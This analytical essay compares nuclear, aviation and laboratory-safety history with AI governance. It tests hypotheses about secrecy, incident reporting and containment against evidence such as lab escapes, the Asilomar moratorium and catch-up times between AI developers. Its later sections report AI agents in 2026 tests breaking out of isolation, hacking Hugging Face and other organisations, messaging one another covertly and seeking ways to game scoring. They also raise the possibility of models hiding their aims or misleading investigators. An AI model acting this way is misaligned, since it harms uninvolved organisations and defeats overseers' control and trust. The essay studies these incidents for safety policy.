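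The hypothesis therefore depends on how many months the leading AI developer is ahead, how much of that lead it would lose if rivals learned its methods, and how long the safety work takes. Researchers can already estimate the current lead by comparing when rival companies reach the same level of ability.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, presented a plan for an international organisation to control the raw materials for atomic energy and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan a few days later, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

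Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from this episode and the years around it. One is that radical proposals may win serious support in the right circumstances. The Baruch Plan, which became official American policy, shows that this is possible. But no later event could prove the lesson wrong, because it is only about what "may" happen in the right circumstances.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, are more definite. They conclude that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. By contrast, they think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers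 share an understanding of what stability would mean.

However, Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the Baruch Plan overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. The two sides distrusted each other, expected different things from the talks and had conflicting interests around the world. A fairer plan might also have failed, so this case alone doesn't show that unfairness was decisive. Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson must also be fairly narrow, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, and most of the world has joined it anyway. Perhaps only countries that expect to catch up insist on equal terms.

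We could test this by collecting past proposals to control military technologies, having someone who doesn't know the outcomes judge which ones would have frozen a rival's disadvantage, and comparing how often governments accepted each kind. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* makes a claim that is easier to check. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that they know of no clear case in which the major powers held back a powerful military technology without having a substitute. One such case would refute the claim, though people could still argue about what counts as "powerful" or as a substitute.

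Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is to some extent a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to rely less on the outcome and more on how leaders formed beliefs and made decisions. This gives us more to study, but the decisions are far from independent because the same small group made many of them in the same crisis. Historians have also written relatively little about the Soviet side, which matters because Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson depends on why the Soviets refused.

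Ord has slightly more to compare, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, which he calls something of a natural experiment. For example, Britain and Germany both measured graphite wrongly, but the Americans told the British about their mistake. Ord still warns against treating the history as a map, and compares it to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land. According to *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. That may be true, but we can't check what would have happened without the project.

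The popular version of the story is also unreliable. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that many accounts make Szilárd and Einstein the heroes and play down the mistakes. He thinks their letter to Roosevelt had little effect on when the Americans built the bomb, and that the turning point came in 1941, when a visitor from Britain convinced important American scientists that a bomb was feasible. The popular version might suggest that a timely letter could change the course of AI, but that lesson would rest on something that probably didn't happen.

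### What inspectors could check

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examines how countries check that others are obeying nuclear agreements, and whether they could do the same for AI. Both tasks involve monitoring companies as well as governments, protecting secrets, dealing with well-funded cheats, and tracking items throughout a country that have both civilian and military uses. But he thinks governments would probably accept less expense and intrusion for AI, because they currently give its security risks a lower priority.

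Hatz concludes that verification for AI could become no harder than problems countries have already handled with nuclear weapons. This would require inspectors to concentrate on things they can check, particularly computer chips, and engineers and governments to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

Researchers can test some of these conditions now. A company could hide a known number of chips among its data centres and see how many a team of inspectors finds. Engineers could build a device that records how long a chip has been running, and pay outsiders to try to fool it. If the inspectors missed half the chips or the outsiders fooled the device in an afternoon, Baker's conclusion would look much too hopeful. Neither test depends on knowing why Stalin's government rejected the Baruch Plan. Of the uses of nuclear history described here, this one most readily produces testable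 claims.

Critics doubt that the tests would go well. Emery-Xu and colleagues think there may be no technical solution to the difficulties of verifying restrictions on advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, while nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an AI system is going to cause harm. Methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous behaviour, but less so for one that limits the number of chips, which inspectors could count without understanding any model.

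Even a successful test would leave the political problem unsolved. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the methods of nuclear control they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

### A general-purpose technology made by companies

The most common criticism of all these comparisons is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, but private companies lead AI development. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that treating AI like nuclear technology raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

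Hatz replies that these critics assume people want to copy nuclear policies directly, whereas many authors want only concepts, warnings or a wider choice of policies. This is a good defence of using nuclear history to generate ideas, but a weaker one when an author also claims that an idea would work. For example, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" may be a useful term, but the threat of attack would deter a state only if its rivals could discover what it was doing in time to act.

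AI has so many uses that an agency trying to inspect all of them would face an enormous task. This may well be a critical disanalogy for proposals to copy the IAEA, but it isn't critical for the secrecy hypothesis. A method can leak however many uses it has, and commercial rivals have an obvious reason to want it.

Some of the supposed differences between nuclear technology and AI also depend on a simplified picture of nuclear technology. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, though people often say that this line is clear for nuclear technology and not for AI. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers spent years negotiating it, and the IAEA didn't open until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

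## What aviation and biosafety history have been used to suggest about AI

The argument from aviation starts from a causal claim, that reporting and investigation made severe air accidents rarer. This is much harder to establish than the starting point of the argument about secrecy, since nobody disputes that Soviet spies obtained secrets of the atomic bomb.

### From a near miss to a repair

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit Mount Weather in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to General Aviation News (2019), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but as NASA (2021) notes, there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

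The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report anything they did or saw that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove names from the reports, look for hazards and warn people who can act on them.

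The FAA also offers limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. When the FAA moved to cut back the immunity in 1979, the president of a pilots' association told a congressional committee that removing it would be "a return to ignorance".

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots. In 2016 the system received 91,970. By September 2017 NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or roughly one for every 230 reports (NASA, 2017). Reporting is voluntary, and more people may have heard of the system or come to trust it, so the increase doesn't show that flying became more dangerous.

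When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It can recommend changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. Investigators usually keep their work separate from assigning blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites a European rule that information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish or sue anyone.

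*Robot Accident Investigation* also notes that organisations such as airlines and hospitals do much of the routine investigation themselves, covering hundreds or thousands of smaller events a year, often within days or weeks. The reporting hypothesis specifies independent investigation, but even if aviation became safer by learning from its failures, airlines may have done much of that learning themselves.

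### Whether reporting made flying safer

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public database of AI failures, reports that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and credits much of the improvement to shared records of accidents and incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats the claim about shared records but relies on the earlier paper, so the two count as one source.

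The 81-fold fall is the combined effect of everything that changed, including more reliable engines, better navigation and training, and stricter aircraft certification. Since 81 is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, four improvements that each cut deaths to a third would account for all of it. If reporting was one of the four, deaths would have fallen 27-fold without it. But the total would be the same if reporting had no effect and the other three each cut deaths somewhat more. The ASRS, which began in 1976, can't explain any earlier improvement.

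The Mount Weather crash shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It prompted the reporting system, but it also happened just as the FAA was ordering airlines to install a device that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground. If such crashes became rarer afterwards, the reports, the device or both could be responsible.

Airlines and countries started reporting programmes in different years, so a researcher could check whether accidents fell faster where a programme had just begun. The researcher could also compare kinds of accident. If reporting works, it should do more to prevent accidents caused by problems crews can report, such as a confusing clearance, than accidents caused by problems nobody has noticed, such as a crack inside an engine.

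Either study would need a great many flights. Suppose that a group of airlines makes 2 million flights a year and has one fatal accident for every 5 million. We would expect four accidents in ten years, or two if reporting halved the rate. But even if reporting had no effect, chance alone would give us two or fewer about 24% of the time. (We invented these numbers, and the calculation assumes that the accidents are independent.)

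The Mount Weather case does show that one near miss had the same cause as a later disaster, and that people knew about the near miss in time to warn others. But we remember the near miss, a United flight, because a crash followed. To learn how often near misses give such a warning, we would also need to count near misses that weren't followed by a crash and crashes that weren't preceded by a near miss.

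### Proposals for AI based on aviation

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a reporting law for the most capable AI systems. Before releasing one, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident. If the company had claimed that its system couldn't help an amateur attack the electricity grid, and then found an amateur using it for that, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the cause and order companies to change their procedures.

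Ortega's definition is clearer than one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm and leaves a company's staff to guess what is plausible. But under Ortega's definition, companies have a reason to claim as little as possible, because any claim might later fail. Ortega suggests the agency could review the documents before release to make sure they include the important claims.

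He justifies the proposal by comparing AI with aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms. In the worst case, an accident or attack in any of these fields could quickly kill thousands of people. He shows that each part of his proposal has a counterpart in existing American rules. For example, laboratories must notify the National Institutes of Health (NIH) within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

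However, the size of the possible harm has nothing to do with whether reporting prevents it. Tsunamis can kill thousands of people, but reporting small waves wouldn't make tsunamis rarer. High stakes are a good reason to want a system that works, and the existing rules show that governments can run something like the one Ortega proposes, but neither is evidence that it would make severe AI accidents rarer.

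Ortega's proposal also differs from American aviation in giving a single agency the power both to investigate incidents and to make the rules. In American aviation, one body investigates accidents and another makes the rules. Ortega's agency would have to investigate itself if its own rules had contributed to an incident.

*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis that is closer to the aviation model. To improve incident reporting under the European Union's AI Act, it would separate reports from legal liability and set up independent investigators. This separation may matter more in AI than it did for American pilots, because the ASRS protects pilots from the FAA's penalties but not from lawsuits, and an AI company may fear lawsuits more than fines. Copying the American immunity rule unchanged might therefore produce few reports.

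In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) emphasise that, unlike earlier technologies, a system built by deep learning cannot be directly analysed or audited against a regulation, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than intentional design. They still want an expert agency to oversee AI, a traditional approach they think has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. But they would add licences, compulsory disclosures about training data and models, formal verification of a system's behaviour and the capacity to intervene rapidly.

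This difference is a bigger problem for certifying a system than for investigating an accident, because a regulator needs to know how the system will behave in new situations, while an investigator has to explain one past event. Nobody can audit a pilot's brain either, and pilots send in most of the ASRS reports. Investigators didn't need to understand the TWA crew's neurons to learn that pilots and controllers could interpret the same clearance differently. Someone investigating an AI failure might similarly find that the system had a password it didn't need, or that nobody was reading its activity log, and a company could fix either problem without understanding the model.

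Pilots make much the same mistakes from one decade to the next because people don't change much, but a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor never did. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* adds that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, while people can use AI anywhere. A warning about a misread clearance is useful to almost every airline crew, whereas one about a chatbot's medical advice may not help a company whose system writes software.

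### Four escapes from laboratories

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. Her mother also caught it, and survived. Parker worked above a laboratory that kept the virus. Official investigators suspected the virus had travelled through a duct, but nobody has established for certain how it reached her.

Researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS in 2004. Investigators blamed virus that staff had tried to inactivate and then handled in an ordinary laboratory without checking that the inactivation had worked. Nine people fell ill, and one researcher's mother died.

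In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, pigs and sheep, appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site. The disease reached eight farms, and the authorities slaughtered the animals there.

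An escape of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in 1979 was much deadlier. Ortega gives a figure of 68 deaths within six weeks.

These cases give the containment hypothesis firmer initial support than aviation gives the reporting hypothesis. One example is enough to show that dangerous organisms sometimes escape from laboratories, but to show that reporting made accidents rarer, we have to estimate how many would have happened without it. The laboratory barriers also failed in different ways, so fixing the drains at Pirbright would not have protected the researchers in Beijing.

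But these laboratories already knew their organisms were dangerous, whereas the containment hypothesis is about testers who don't yet know what their system can do and may therefore choose precautions that are too weak.

### Why a list of escapes gives no rate

To calculate how often dangerous organisms escape from laboratories, we need to count the laboratories, or preferably the experiments, as well as the escapes. Suppose we know of three escapes in thirty years. If 100 laboratories handled dangerous organisms throughout that time, there was one escape for every 1,000 years of laboratory work. If 10,000 did, there was one for every 100,000 years.

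The list is probably also incomplete. In 1978 smallpox was no longer spreading anywhere in the world, Britain had no foot-and-mouth disease before the Pirbright leak, and there was no SARS outbreak elsewhere when the researchers in Beijing fell ill, so a laboratory was an obvious suspect in each case. A researcher who caught ordinary influenza at work would probably assume that she had caught it outside the laboratory. Similarly, if an AI system broke into an outside network during a test, its role could go unrecognised because the victim might think a human hacker had done it.

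The rate of escapes may also have changed. David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) claims that decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate of laboratory accidents, but gives no figures. If he is right, a rate from the 1970s would be too high for a modern laboratory. It might still be a better guide to AI testing than a modern rate, because AI testing is a much younger practice.

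The containment hypothesis is only that tests will "sometimes" cause harm, but how much to spend on containment depends on roughly how often they do. If developers run 1,000 risky tests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm outside the test, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is only 1%.

### The moratorium before Asilomar

In the 1970s, biologists faced a problem closer to that of AI testers. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) describes how, in 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment on hold after talking to colleagues.

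New methods soon made such combinations, known as recombinant DNA, much easier to produce. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Some scientists disagreed, but everybody complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium and recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier. It also advised against doing a few experiments at all. The NIH made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

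To judge whether efforts to prepare for AI risk are unrealistically ambitious, Grace asked whether the Asilomar conference had succeeded under similar conditions. As with AI, the risk was fairly new and hard to reason about, and scientists couldn't safely learn by trial and error. But at Asilomar, many leading biologists supported the effort, and laboratories could already do the experiments that worried them. Grace found no sign that the conference prepared for any danger more than fifteen years away, so it is weak evidence about whether scientists will hold back because of a distant risk.

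The Asilomar episode is better evidence that scientists can stop research for a short time. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. It succeeded where Szilárd's 1939 plan had failed, although neither had legal force. Grace reports several possible reasons for Asilomar's success, including the small size of the field, scientists' fear of outside regulation, and a law professor's talk on the last night about who would be liable if someone got hurt. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder today. Still, companies eventually followed the Asilomar guidelines more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

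We can't tell from Asilomar whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster, since the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. As one precaution, scientists had developed strains of *E. coli* that supposedly couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected. Grace also explains why ordinary precautions may be inadequate for an extreme risk. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and new procedures halve the chance of escape. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism gives people a stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

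According to Berg, laboratories created a huge number of recombinant organisms in the years after Asilomar with no serious consequences. Any test of the containment hypothesis should count these experiments as well as the escapes in Birmingham and Beijing. Grace suggests finding out how often harmless organisms escaped during those years. AI testers could similarly place a harmless file just outside the test environment and check whether any system reaches it.

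The biologists were also poor judges of the safety of their own work. Several noticed that people considered their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own research. If AI researchers are similar, the team that runs a test shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is safe.

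### Manheim's objection and a reply

Manheim thinks the differences between biological risk and AI risk are more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists increasingly understand, while AI could cause harm through computer networks, political institutions, infrastructure and many other routes. Disease control has reporting systems, international bans and decades of practice, but Manheim found no comparable standards for AI in 2024. Biologists also have a personal reason to follow safety rules, since they could be the first to fall ill.

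A reader named Steve objected that it makes no sense to ask whether the similarities or the differences are more compelling in general. He and Manheim are very alike in anatomy but probably quite different in their taste in films. Whether a difference invalidates a point made with an analogy depends on the point. For example, someone might predict that governments will neglect AI safety even after a frightening accident, because they neglected pandemic preparation after COVID-19. The fact that an AI system isn't a virus wouldn't refute this prediction, because the prediction is about governments.

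Manheim replied that many people make less careful comparisons, saying that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens or poses uncontrollable risks as pathogens do, without specifying what the two have in common. He did not object to narrower claims, such as that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. He had also written in the original post that the differences alone were not a reason to reject similar policies.

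Manheim and Steve disagree less than the post's title suggests. Manheim is right to object to vague comparisons, but Steve's test is the right one for a hypothesis with a stated mechanism.

### Which differences would be critical

The difference that Judge and colleagues emphasise would be critical to the reporting hypothesis if investigators could hardly ever find a cause that companies could remove. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage, so a low success rate today might reflect inexperience rather than a permanent limit. In any case, investigators don't always need to understand the model.

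A more serious difference would arise if an AI system could hide its aims. An AI with harmful aims might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, which would leave no near misses to report. A faulty altimeter's failures aren't timed to do the most damage. This disanalogy would be critical for accidents caused by hidden aims, but not for those that begin with a careless setting or an ignored warning, where small failures could still reveal the cause of large ones. The reporting hypothesis could therefore be true of some severe AI accidents and false of others, and a good average record might hide the second kind.

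Most of the differences Manheim lists make the containment hypothesis more likely. An AI system that can do harm in many ways is harder to contain than a virus that can only infect bodies. AI testers also rarely risk their own health, so they have less personal reason to be careful. The same was true of staff at Pirbright, since foot-and-mouth disease hardly ever infects people. Another difference is that an AI system that escapes a test may not copy itself as a virus does. This may limit the harm it does, but the system could still damage the first network it reaches.

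The most important difference would be that AI testers can do without the dangerous part of the experiment. A biologist who wants to know how a live virus spreads usually needs a live virus. An AI tester might be able to learn whether a system can break into networks by giving it an imitation network on a computer with no outside connection. If such tests gave reliable answers, and testers used them, the mechanism would not operate because the system would have no route out. But a capable system might notice that the network was fake and behave differently, or the test might require tools that work only online. Testers would also have to confirm that the computer was isolated, since they could be mistaken, as the researchers in Beijing were when they thought they were using a safe substitute.

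## What evidence from AI itself says about the three hypotheses

By December 2026, researchers had measured how quickly AI developers catch up with one another, which provides evidence about the secrecy hypothesis. AI systems had also broken into real organisations during tests, which provides evidence about the containment hypothesis. For the reporting hypothesis, we have little evidence beyond the record of how companies disclosed and investigated those break-ins.

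### How long a leading developer stays ahead

Some developers keep their models' weights private, while others publish them so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

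The figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the gap would be six months. Open-weight developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

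In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, separately estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. The best open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, released that June by the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and about as well as one from seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to other abilities. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

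When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be right, because two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI doesn't claim to know whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

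For the secrecy hypothesis, the most important gap is between the leader and its closest rival, which is usually another company with a closed model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for roughly a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. But a company stays in the lead when it replaces its own top model. Globaia, using the same index, counts only 12 changes between companies, though its count may cover a different period. Companies therefore stay ahead for longer than seven weeks on average, but probably not for much longer than a few months.

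A government that worries only about foreign rivals has more time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Nobody knows whether these leads are long enough for the safety work on a system much more capable than today's. They would usually have left time for two weeks of work. GPT-4's lead would have left time for six months, but no single model since has had a lead that long.

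### What the small gaps don't tell us

If AI secrets leak as nuclear secrets did, we would expect leads to be short. But we would also expect short leads if rivals made the same discoveries independently, read about them in published papers, or used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

The cause of a short lead may not matter much for the secrecy hypothesis. If rivals can work out the leader's methods unaided, guarding those methods more closely won't preserve the lead, and the hypothesis is true even if nobody steals anything. But the cause matters for a prediction based on Soviet spying, because a short lead is not evidence that spies are at work in AI companies.

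Distillation is harder to interpret because it requires access to the leader's model. The companies in these comparisons had released their models, at least to customers. If a developer withheld its system until it had made it safe, rivals would have no answers to train on. The published scores also leave out any better model that a company is using internally. For both reasons, a developer that kept its model as well as its methods secret might stay ahead for longer than these figures suggest.

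The measurements make the secrecy hypothesis more probable, mainly by ruling out the possibility that leading companies are routinely years ahead. To learn how much secrecy delays rivals, a researcher could compare how long they took to match the leader's published advances with how long they took to match its secret ones. If the times were about the same, secrecy would be causing very little delay.

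### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) added that they had used four accounts on four other services.

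METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI intended them to work separately, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how a program would score the test.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, describes how a simple mistake can lead models to target real systems. Irregular invented a name for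 a fictional target and later discovered that a real website had the same name. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real site.

The problem continued after these disclosures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organisation's test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't reach any private data.

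These cases confirm the containment hypothesis. Hugging Face had nothing to do with OpenAI's experiment, yet it lost control of servers and private code. As with the laboratory escapes, we can't calculate a rate from a list of cases. METR says that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, but dividing 700 by that number wouldn't give a useful estimate of the risk per test. The agents influenced one another, so the 700 count as one large accident, and nobody has published how many other tests the company ran without trouble.

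### Ten runs out of 122

AISI has published the only results that include the uneventful runs. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but its volunteer maintainer refused the change.

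AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. We can work out from these totals how the ten runs were divided.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% measures how often AISI found actions that went beyond the limits of the test, not the probability that a test causes harm. Most of these actions failed. Some had a limited effect outside the test, but AISI found no resulting harm. By the standard of the containment hypothesis, the 122 runs contain ten near misses and no confirmed accident.

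The ten runs were not independent either. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. If the first agent had behaved differently, several of the later cases might not have happened. The 8% figure is also not a reliable guide to other tests, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

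Those conditions are a strong reason not to apply the figure to products people buy, but a weaker objection to the containment hypothesis, which is about tests. AISI says its settings have been common practice in testing advanced models. Testers remove safeguards to learn the most a model can do. AISI is now restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, so even its own next 122 runs may go differently.

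There have probably been more cases than are known. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose. A less expert victim might not have known that an AI agent was involved. AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

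### From the first warning to disclosure

The events before the attack on Hugging Face are the best direct evidence so far about the reporting hypothesis. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
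| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | Agents in the restarted tests regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

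If OpenAI's dates are right, nearly all of the ten days it took to tell Hugging Face about the attack passed before it knew what its agents had done. The Tom's Hardware headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, makes the company sound slow to own up. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. A law requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have made no difference here.

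The more harmful delay was inside OpenAI. One team had seen the warning signs in late May, but the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. They fixed some of the flaws and let testing resume. As before the crash at Mount Weather, a warning didn't reach the people who needed it. This supports an assumption behind the reporting hypothesis, that near misses and serious accidents in AI can share causes. But here too, we know about the warning because an accident followed.

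### Whether investigators found causes they could remove

Investigators also had to be able to trace an AI failure to something a company could change. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Agents stuck on impossible tasks seem to have done most of the searching for ways around the rules. AISI similarly concluded that very hard or misconfigured tasks probably contributed to its own incident, though some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed within them.

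Both organisations could act on this without understanding how a model works internally. They could remove broken tasks or let an agent give up. They could also watch tests as they happen, which neither had done well enough. The two organisations found similar causes, which is encouraging for the reporting hypothesis because one tester's report could then be useful to another.

So far, though, a warning hasn't been enough to prevent the next incident. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked another company during a test. AISI was still allowing internet access and had no live monitoring of the test. It admits that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI had little time to respond, and OpenAI's first announcement gave few details. The October events are harder to excuse, because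 OpenAI had published a full report by then. But nobody can count the incidents that other testers avoided because they read the report.

### Who investigated

Hugging Face, the victim, at first disclosed more than OpenAI did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts what the two had published by 29 July. Four weeks later, OpenAI released a 37-page account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

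Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They don't work for OpenAI, so they count as independent in the sense the reporting hypothesis requires. But OpenAI chose which dates and questions they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or whether the planned repairs would work. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

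The investigators also had too much to read, with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, a problem aviation investigators don't have with a flight recorder.

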